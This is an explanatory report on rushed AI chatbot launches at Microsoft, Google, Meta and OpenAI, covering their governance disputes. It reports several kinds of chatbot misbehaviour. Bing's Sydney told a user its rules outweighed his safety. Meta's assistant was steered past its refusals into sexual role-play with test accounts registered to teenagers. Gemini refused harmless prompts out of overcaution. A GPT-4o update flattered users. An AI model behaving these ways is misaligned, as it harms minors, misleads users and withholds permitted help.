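Soon after the launch, users found that long conversations could turn strange. The chatbot told Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published its hidden instructions, that its rules were more important than not harming him. Jordi Ribas, who led search and AI at Microsoft, said that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce answers "in a tone that we did not intend".

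This explanation is plausible because a language model reads the whole conversation each time it writes a reply, so an argument or a declaration of love becomes part of the text it is continuing. As the conversation gets longer, Microsoft's original instructions are likely to have less influence. Limiting the number of exchanges keeps this text from building up without changing the model, but it doesn't prevent a false answer to the first question.

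The cap did Microsoft little harm. According to its own figures, most users found what they wanted within five exchanges, and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft could therefore have launched with the cap and gradually relaxed it, as it later did, reaching 30 exchanges by June. It said it had not fully envisioned people using a search tool for social entertainment.

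Microsoft's executives defended the launch as a way of learning. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing, made a similar argument to Axios that month. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". They had a point, because millions of users will try things that no test team thinks of. But it is a weak defence of this launch, because Microsoft had already tried the chatbot outside the lab, in India, and at least two people there had reported the problem.

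### The disputed GPT-4 test in India

In February 2023, Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was a chat feature "based on earlier models" and that lessons from it had informed the new Bing. This first account made the Indian tests sound old and only loosely connected to the new product. Microsoft did not say which model Gupta had been talking to in November.

If that model was GPT-4, Microsoft had probably broken its agreement with OpenAI to take such models to the joint Deployment Safety Board first. OpenAI has said that it spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. People in India would therefore have been using, without being told, a version from the middle of that work.

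In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. If he is right, the board had evidence of the problem before the February 2023 launch.

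Kokotajlo was partly repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft denied his claim. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, according to the NZ Herald's version of the story. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical of the claim, which was fair at the time. It noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the story and that Microsoft had denied it.

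Later reporting has mostly supported Kokotajlo. In a 2025 book on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. According to the newspaper's account, as given in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, an independent director of OpenAI heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

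In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the part about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director at the time, learned of it informally. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

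Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, but accounts differ on when it confirmed this. Madhyamam reports that the confirmation came after the New Yorker article. However, in a copy of the 2024 New York Times story on The Lowdown Blog (2024), Shaw "initially" denied the claims, while in the NZ Herald's copy he disputed them. The Times seems to have updated its story, so Microsoft probably changed its account in June 2024, nearly two years before the New Yorker article.

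The accounts also disagree about what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership did not learn of the deployment at the time. Both can be true if OpenAI's staff assumed that Microsoft had followed their advice. But Altman's silence at the board meeting counts against him only if he knew about the deployment by then. Business Today (2025), drawing on Hagey's book, instead says that OpenAI, not Microsoft, released GPT-4 without full approval.

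Microsoft's 2023 statement and its later confirmation are easier to reconcile. Most likely, Sydney ran on older models from 2020, and Microsoft tried GPT-4 in it for some users in the second half of 2022. If so, the original statement was true about how Sydney began but left out the important part, the GPT-4 trial. Nobody has shown publicly which model generated the replies to Gupta.

Musk v. OpenAI, in which co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission, went to trial in spring 2026. Testimony in the case addressed the same safety board but mostly concerned a later model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the board, Futurism reported. The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. McCauley also accused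 Altman of misleading people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book, describes a third incident. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

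Musk's side had an obvious interest in making Altman look careless. One of its witnesses, the nonprofit-governance expert David Schizer, based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. He said a board could not accept a launch without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner testified that when the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they were more concerned about his leadership and his relationships with investors than about ChatGPT's safety. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but the case did not depend on whether Microsoft had permission to run a test in India.

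No published account describes a penalty for Microsoft. Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so neither had much reason to start a dispute over a test that had already happened.

### The end of the ethics and society team

Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team on 6 March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, during company-wide cuts of 10,000 jobs. The team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020. Its members worked with designers and engineers to turn Microsoft's responsible-AI principles into product features, and made a role-playing card game to help colleagues imagine how a product could hurt someone.

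Microsoft had already cut the team to about seven people in October 2022 by moving the other members to different groups. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who reported the layoff in the newsletter Platformer, obtained a recording of the meeting where John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, explained the reorganisation. Montgomery said the pressure from Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly was "very, very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, saying the pressures would remain the same.

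The recording is unusually good evidence because Montgomery had no reason to exaggerate the haste when privately explaining the decision to people who stood to lose from it. The meeting took place more than a month before ChatGPT came out, so Microsoft was already rushing to use OpenAI's models before it had a popular rival product to answer.

One of the team's last projects was a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned that the tool could imitate living artists so closely that it would threaten their income, and proposed ways to limit this. Former employees said Microsoft had adopted none of the proposals when it launched the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns.

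Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and oversees the review of sensitive products. In May 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. The company had lost a group that helped product teams apply the rules, though some headlines wrongly implied that it had dismissed everyone who worked on AI ethics. Former members of the group said that designers often could not tell from the office's principles what they were supposed to do.

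Other Microsoft managers felt the same urgency. In an internal email that The New York Times quoted in April 2023, the executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to release a product often wins in the long run just because it started first.

### Google's code red and Bard

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, according to The New York Times, and moved staff from other projects to work on AI products. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later suggested that other people at the company had used the phrase. The change was quick, since Pichai and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told employees that December that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because people trust its answers.

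By January, Google planned to show more than 20 AI products during the year. A presentation seen by The New York Times said the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. It also described a "green lane", a faster route through the reviews that check whether a product is fair and ethical.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft's event. An advertisement showed Bard claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7 percent that day, which took about $100 billion off its market value.

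When Google's shares fell, investors were probably reacting to the possibility that it would lose its hold on search more than to the astronomy mistake itself, though the mistake made that loss look more likely. Google's presentation in Paris on the same day was thin, and Microsoft had just shown a product that looked ready. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including wrong figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts, which the engineer Dmitri Brereton found a few days later. Microsoft's shares did not suffer a comparable fall.

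Google responded by testing more. It gave Bard to a group of outside testers, and Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours with it. Many disliked it. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one employee had called Bard a "pathological liar". Another called it "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. Bard's advice on landing a plane would have led to a crash, and its advice on scuba diving could have killed someone.

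Members of Google's responsible-innovation team also objected. In a risk evaluation submitted in March, they wrote that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to Bloomberg, their director, Jen Gennai, overruled the evaluation. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with better safeguards and disclaimers. In both accounts, leaders launched Bard against the advice of the people assigned to review it, which makes it one of the clearest known cases of such an override.

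Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. The company used a waiting list, called Bard an experiment and warned that it could be wrong. The launch caused no great scandal, which is some evidence that Google's leaders were right to judge a limited release tolerable. But seven weeks later, Google removed the waiting list and extended Bard to 180 countries and territories.

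Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called this kind of competition "a race to the bottom", in which companies release products before anyone fully understands how they behave. Nadella had sounded more cheerful about the competition in February 2023, when he told The Verge that he hoped Google would show that it could dance, and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

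### Gemini's images and AI Overviews

Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, shortly after adding an image generator. Within weeks, users were sharing Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American founding fathers who were not white. On 22 February, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran search, gave two causes. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, so that a request for "a doctor" would not always produce a white man, but had not made exceptions for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. The trouble therefore began with a safety measure that Google had not tested enough. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said the company had "definitely messed up" and mostly blamed a lack of thorough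 testing.

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 percent on 26 February. Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised clearer product guidelines, a better launch process and more red-teaming. Google kept the feature off for six months and began restoring it in late August 2024, first for paying users and with a newer model that would not make realistic pictures of identifiable people.

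The improved launch process did not prevent more embarrassing answers. On 14 May 2024, less than three months after Pichai's promise, Google began showing AI Overviews, its AI-written answers to searches, to everyone in the United States. One recommended adding glue to pizza sauce so the cheese would stick, repeating an old joke from the forum site Reddit. Another advised eating at least one small rock a day, a suggestion taken from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

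In these cases Google's system had accurately summarised a real web page but failed to detect that it was a joke. A better language model or a rule about which sites to trust might have prevented this. Liz Reid, the new head of search, announced more than a dozen changes at the end of May. Google limited its use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead, improved its detection of nonsensical questions and showed fewer overviews where they were unhelpful. Reid also said that overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries, a figure that excludes ordinary factual mistakes because they break no policy.

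Google kept AI Overviews running throughout the criticism, although it had taken only days to disable Gemini's images of people. Search is much more important to its business, and an occasional absurd answer is easier to defend than a category of offensive images. By 2025 critics were also objecting to Google's safety documentation, after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

Public measurements of AI Overviews' accuracy came late. In April 2026 The New York Times published tests in which Oumi, an AI start-up, put thousands of factual questions with known answers to Google. AI Overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer version of Gemini. But more than half of the correct answers in February linked to pages that did not fully support them, a larger share than in October. Google objected that the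 questions did not resemble what people really search for. The objection is reasonable because the questions were designed to be difficult, and the error rate on everyday searches is probably lower.

Even a much lower error rate would produce many wrong answers, because Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. If overviews appeared on a fifth of them and 1 percent were wrong, people would see ten billion wrong answers a year. Few would notice, because users rarely click on the sources. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that they did so in only about 1 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary.

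Some of the remaining mistakes are more serious than the advice to put glue on pizza. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that one of Google's AI overviews had included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat food. Specialists said patients need the opposite. The newspaper also found misleading ranges for liver blood tests. Google disputed parts of the reporting but removed overviews for some of the liver-test searches.

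### What the rush cost and gained

Alphabet's shares fell sharply after the Bard mistake and again after the Gemini images, but they recovered within about three months the first time and about one month the second. The second recovery coincided with news that Apple was discussing using Gemini on the iPhone. Investors seem to have treated both episodes as signs of whether Google could compete, and they forgave the company when the signs improved. This gave Google's leaders a stronger reason to launch convincing products than to launch carefully.

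Microsoft gained very little in search. When it launched the new Bing, it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. StatCounter estimated Bing's share of searches worldwide at about 3 percent in January 2023, 3.4 percent at the end of that year and around 4 percent in 2025. Microsoft's revenue from search and news advertising rose from about $12 billion in the year to June 2023 to about $14 billion two years later. That increase is roughly what Microsoft had said one percentage point was worth, and some of it would have come from ordinary growth.

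Testifying in the Google antitrust trial in October 2023, Nadella denied that AI had dramatically shifted Bing's market share and said that downloads of the app were not "something you write home about" (Fortune, 2023). He had a reason to play down AI's effect, since the case against Google was stronger if even a much-improved Bing could not win users. StatCounter's figures still suggest that he was right about Bing's share.

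Microsoft may have gained more outside search than in it. In January 2023 Smith sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a cumulative $13 billion investment in OpenAI, according to GeekWire, which covered Nadella's testimony in the Musk case. Bing Chat helped Microsoft present itself as a leader in AI just as it was preparing to sell Copilot and more cloud computing to businesses. Nobody can say how much of that business depended on launching in February 2023. Microsoft would probably not have lost much of it by waiting a few weeks to read the Indian complaints and set a cap on conversations.

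Google protected its main business. Its search revenue grew from $162 billion in 2022 to about $225 billion in 2025, and its share of searches slipped only slightly, to around 90 percent. It might have done as well if it had released AI Overviews more slowly and made it more accurate, but people were starting to take some of their questions elsewhere, mostly to ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

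## How did Meta decide what its chatbots could say to children?

Meta employees discussed whether the company's chatbots should flirt with teenagers, wrote rules on the subject and took their disagreements to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The strange answers from Bing and Google, by contrast, were mostly unintended. Part of Meta's discussion is public because New Mexico sued the company in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, and later obtained internal emails and messages about the chatbots.

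The dispute was mainly about AI characters, which are chatbots with a name, a picture and a back story. Meta made some and let users build others. They run on the same technology as the Meta AI assistant. Product staff tried to steer people towards using the characters for holiday planning and homework, but most users of the characters wanted companionship, often romantic, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025).

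### A chatbot that was too dull

Meta at first set strict limits on racy conversation. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's resisted much better than its rivals', but it was also more boring. Product managers later told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious, according to people familiar with the episode. Meta then relaxed its limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. It did so despite warnings from staff that adults would be able to role-play with characters posing as minors, and that minors would be able to reach sexual characters.

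Meta announced its first chatbot characters in September 2023. That month Senator Edward Markey asked Zuckerberg to keep minors away from the chatbots and warned that Meta was "rushing out a product prematurely". In a second letter, Markey (2025) wrote that Meta had disregarded his request and ignored his question about whether it had studied the social and emotional effects on young users. In its 2023 reply, Meta did confirm that it also built its models on data from teenagers.

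### The objections of early 2024

DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries the Reuters report on New Mexico's filing, which became public on 26 January 2026. The earliest messages in the report date from January 2024, when Meta was about to release the companion chatbots. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions with under-18 personas and did not think that making and marketing such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

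Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024), dated 9 January, publicly announced policies to keep teenagers safe and limit the sensitive content they see on Instagram and Facebook. Those policies covered what other people post. A chatbot's replies come from Meta's own product, so one would expect the company to hold them to at least as strict a standard.

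Zuckerberg seems to have accepted part of the safety staff's case. In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted relayed Zuckerberg's view that companions should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not use under-18 characters for romance. This left unclear whether the limit on explicit conversations covered older teenagers, and it did not rule out romantic but non-explicit conversations with younger ones.

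According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to frame the subject around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex".

In messages between two employees in March, one wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", meaning a switch that would let a parent disable the chatbots. The leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. According to the messages, staff were also working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. Since 2021 Meta had listed "transparency and control" among its responsible-AI principles, but that did not commit it to giving parents a switch.

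Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the approach unwise. In an email, he worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, and he predicted a backlash from society.

The people who objected were senior and included Meta's executives in charge of child safety policy, safety and public policy. They could advise, but the product group and Zuckerberg made the decisions.

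### What the filing leaves open

The filing is good evidence of what safety staff advised but weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because he wrote none of the messages or memos it cites. New Mexico's lawyers also chose the documents, shortly before a trial, to support their claim that he had rejected his staff's recommendations. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking". He said even these documents showed that Zuckerberg had directed that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 chatbots for romance.

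Stone's reading fits the February documents fairly well. The racier conversation in the meeting summary was for adults, and "less restrictive than proposed" is hard to interpret without seeing the proposal. The refusal of parental controls is harder to reconcile with his account, though the evidence for it is also third-hand, since one employee told another what product leaders had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* printed a statement in which Meta pointed to the controls it had promised in October 2025 but did not address whether Zuckerberg had refused them in 2024.

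Other evidence makes the state's version more plausible. Nine months before the filing, The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg was reluctant to add limits for teenagers and had at first vetoed a proposal to restrict "companionship" bots to older teens. In autumn 2024 he criticised managers for being slow to make the bots more humanlike, and asked why they needed such strict guardrails. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he told them, according to employees. Jeff Horwitz wrote both this story and the later one for Reuters, so some of his sources may overlap. But the emails in the filing came from Meta's own records and broadly agree with what employees told him.

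His remark about Snapchat and TikTok is the clearest sign of commercial pressure in the case. Meta's social networks depend on people's attention, so the company had more to gain than Microsoft or Google from a chatbot that people would talk to for hours, and more to lose if they did so in another company's app.

Safety staff won one change without outside help. After they had lobbied for a long time and enlisted more senior executives, Zuckerberg approved a ban in late 2024 on registered teen accounts using characters built by other users. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. Employees probably had no formal review that could have forced a decision, since they needed a campaign to get one. The ban did not cover the Meta AI assistant, which stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over.

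### The Journal's test accounts

The Wall Street Journal began testing the chatbots in January 2025 after hearing about the staff's concerns. Over several months, its reporters held hundreds of conversations using accounts registered to users of different ages. They tested the assistant, user-built characters, and voices provided by actors. Meta had paid these actors for the rights to their voices and assured them that it would keep their voices out of sexual conversations.

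The assistant took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the user began by giving an age and school grade. It often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene. Most of the popular user-built companions would role-play sexual scenarios with adults, and some of them presented themselves as minors.

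An employee had already written in an internal note that red-teaming had produced several examples of Meta's AI breaking its rules within a few prompts, even after the tester claimed to be 13. Product leaders still told safety staff they were comfortable with the balance between usage and propriety.

These results also weaken Meta's later defence of Zuckerberg. Even if he directed in February 2024 that younger teenagers should not have explicit chats and that adults should not have romantic chats with under-18 characters, the product allowed both about a year later. Meta may never have turned his instructions into working filters, or later decisions may have relaxed them, but the public documents do not show which.

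Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and as coming with guidelines on what a model could and could not produce. It did not mention companionship or romantic role-play, so a parent who read it carefully would have had no reason to ask about either.

Meta said the testing was manipulative and unrepresentative, and called the use it portrayed "hypothetical". The complaint is partly fair, because the newspaper did not report how often its tests succeeded and could not tell how many teenagers had such conversations. However, companionship was the most common use of the characters, and Clegg had expected teenagers to use them in just this way.

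Meta still changed the product after seeing the findings. It made a separate version of the assistant for teen accounts that would not take romantic scenarios beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. The fix relied heavily on the age listed in the account, and in tests shortly before publication the assistant still often allowed romantic scenarios with users who said only in the chat that they were underage. A character built around a sexualised schoolgirl was also still available to adults two months after the reporters sent Meta transcripts of it.

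Three days after the article, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg, accusing Meta of putting profit before children's safety. In May, state attorneys general wrote to Meta about the same conversations (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Meta does not appear to have revised its written rules in response to either letter.

### The rules that Meta had written down

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document is more than 200 pages long and sets out, with examples, which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the company's chatbots. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies and then train it to produce more of those that score well, so a bad example in the standards could affect many conversations that nobody at Meta ever looked at.

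Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters report published by Global News. They permitted compliments on a child's body, and one example involved an eight-year-old, but they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let Meta AI write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and invent stories about public figures as long as it labelled the stories untrue.

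According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone said these passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He conceded that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to release the new version. A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals, not policy.

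The passage permitting romantic talk looks more like a product decision that Meta later regretted than a drafting error, though this is an inference, because Meta has not said who wrote it or when. A bad example can slip into a document of that length, but this was a general rule with several examples under it. It matches the work on romance chatbots for under-18s that employees had described in March 2024. It is also compatible with Zuckerberg's reported position that February, when he objected to explicit conversations with younger teenagers but not to romantic ones.

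Even if Meta is right about the error, its release review was flawed, because three departments and an ethicist would have approved a rule that contradicted company policy, and the contradiction would have remained until a journalist pointed it out. Their approval may also have made it harder for employees to challenge the product, since a worried engineer would have found that the lawyers and the ethicist had already agreed to it.

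Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces the material itself. She said the legal answers were still unclear, but the moral question was plainly different. Much of Meta's experience was in moderating other people's posts, where it can defend a permissive rule as respect for a user's freedom of expression. The term "non-censorship" in the February 2024 summary seems to come from that argument, which is much less convincing when the company's own software produces the material.

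Two senators asked Meta how it had made the decision. Hawley (2025), a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation the day after the Reuters report. He demanded every draft of the standards and records of who had decided to change them, when and why. Markey, a Democrat, asked in September how Meta had approved the examples and whether its red team used the document. Zuckerberg declined to testify at a hearing that month, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *ICYMI*. Most of what the public has since learned about the decisions came from New Mexico's lawsuit.

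### How teenagers lost access to the characters

By October 2025 Meta had restricted teenagers to a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. It then announced the parental controls that staff had apparently failed to get in 2024. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), by the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer, promised that parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with characters, block particular ones and see the topics their children discussed. Meta expected to start introducing these controls early the next year. It withdrew the characters from teenagers altogether before delivering the controls for them.

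The announcements overlapped with the New Mexico case:

- 10 October 2025: Meta tells the court that producing its chatbot records before the trial is "entirely infeasible", according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).
- 17 October: Meta announces the parental controls.
- 7 November: New Mexico wins the argument over the records.
- 23 January 2026: Meta says it will pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks.
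- 26 January: The filing with the staff's emails becomes public.
- 2 February: The trial begins.

Meta gave a different reason for the pause, saying that it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why teenagers lost the old characters in the meantime, since companies usually keep a product running until its replacement is ready. Meta knew which records it had handed over and when the trial would start, so the lawsuit probably affected the timing, although no public document proves it.

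The press and the courts did most to change the policy. Reporters got the quickest results. Meta altered the assistant after seeing one set of their findings and deleted the rules on romance after receiving questions about another, but each change dealt only with what the reporters had found. The much broader withdrawal came when Meta faced a jury and the release of its own emails. Meta's staff had identified the problem in internal review more than a year before the newspapers did, but this led only to the partial ban of late 2024. The effect of Congress is the hardest to judge, because Markey's 2023 request had no visible result and the senators' later demands came amid press coverage and lawsuits.

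These changes were voluntary, so Meta could in principle have reversed them all. It is no longer entirely free to do so in New Mexico, where the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires it to prevent romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with under-18s. The ruling came in August, the same month as Meta's wider agreement on teenagers with 51 attorneys general, announced in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

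### What teenagers and parents have now

Teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant, which Meta says has age-appropriate protections on by default. Meta aims for the assistant not to give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film rated for ages 13 and over. The Motion Picture Association's ratings inspired this rule, and after an agreement with the association, Meta added a note that the association had neither helped with the settings nor endorsed them.

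Withdrawing the characters dealt with only part of the problem, because the assistant had also engaged in sexual role-play with the 13-year-old test accounts. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, rated Meta's AI companions unsafe for under-18s. It also found that Meta AI's safety systems failed in every mode it tested, including on suicide and eating disorders. Those tests took place before the latest changes, so they don't show how the assistant behaves today.

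In April 2026 Meta gave parents who supervise a teen account a list of the topics their child had raised with the assistant in the past seven days. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) gives examples such as school, entertainment, and health and wellbeing, with narrower categories under each. According to a Meta help page, parents cannot read the teenager's messages or the replies, and the teenager can also see the list. This preserves some privacy, which older teenagers especially may reasonably want. But a parent who sees "mental health" on the list cannot tell whether the teenager was asking about homework or was in crisis.

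Meta has tried to cover the most serious cases separately. In July it said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats with its AI suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). It has also set up an AI Wellbeing Expert Council, which includes people affiliated with several universities and a suicide-prevention organisation. Meta's teams meet the council regularly for its views on products for teenagers. Meta has described the council's role as giving input and has not mentioned any power to stop a launch.

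On 5 October, Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Parents can also choose a "Limited Content" setting there, which narrows the conversations a teenager can have. These controls apply only if a parent turns supervision on. Meta said in April that the number of supervised teenagers in the United States had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the number.

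Meta has not given a date for the characters' return to teen accounts. It also has not announced a way for parents to turn the assistant off, although employees had asked in March 2024 for a switch covering all generative AI.

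## Can good user ratings hide a safety problem?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that users had preferred in a test. It withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Researchers use the term sycophancy for telling people what they want to hear even when it is wrong or bad for them. OpenAI found that the updated model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

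Meta's staff knew that their chatbots might flirt with teenagers and argued about whether to allow it. At OpenAI, nobody seems to have wanted the model to flatter users. As Fortune pointed out at the time, flattery was already ruled out by the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The flattering update passed review largely because OpenAI gave most weight to evidence of whether people liked it.

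### How the update passed review

OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from 29 April, it blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from 2 May 2025, covers the training and the release decision in detail and is unusually frank for a company's account of its own mistake.

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. Staff first give it good answers to imitate, then use reinforcement learning to steer it towards answers that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and is liked by users.

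For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 4 and 9 respectively. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the score and user ratings for the rest, the frank answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. If the main signal's share falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, and training pushes the model towards flattery although nobody decided to reward it.

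OpenAI then tested the new model. It generally did well on automatic tests of its behaviour in conversation and of skills such as maths and coding. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with other users'. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

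The doubts came from experts who spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that some of them thought the model felt slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

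These accounts are hard to fully reconcile, though people may have discussed the problem on Slack without recording it as a formal test result. In both accounts, the experts had only an impression, while the numbers were favourable. OpenAI launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. The case was milder than Google's launch of Bard, where reviewers had written that the product was not ready.

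The reversal was quick:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI begins the rollout, and completes it the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of complaints and monitoring, staff conclude that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night they change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

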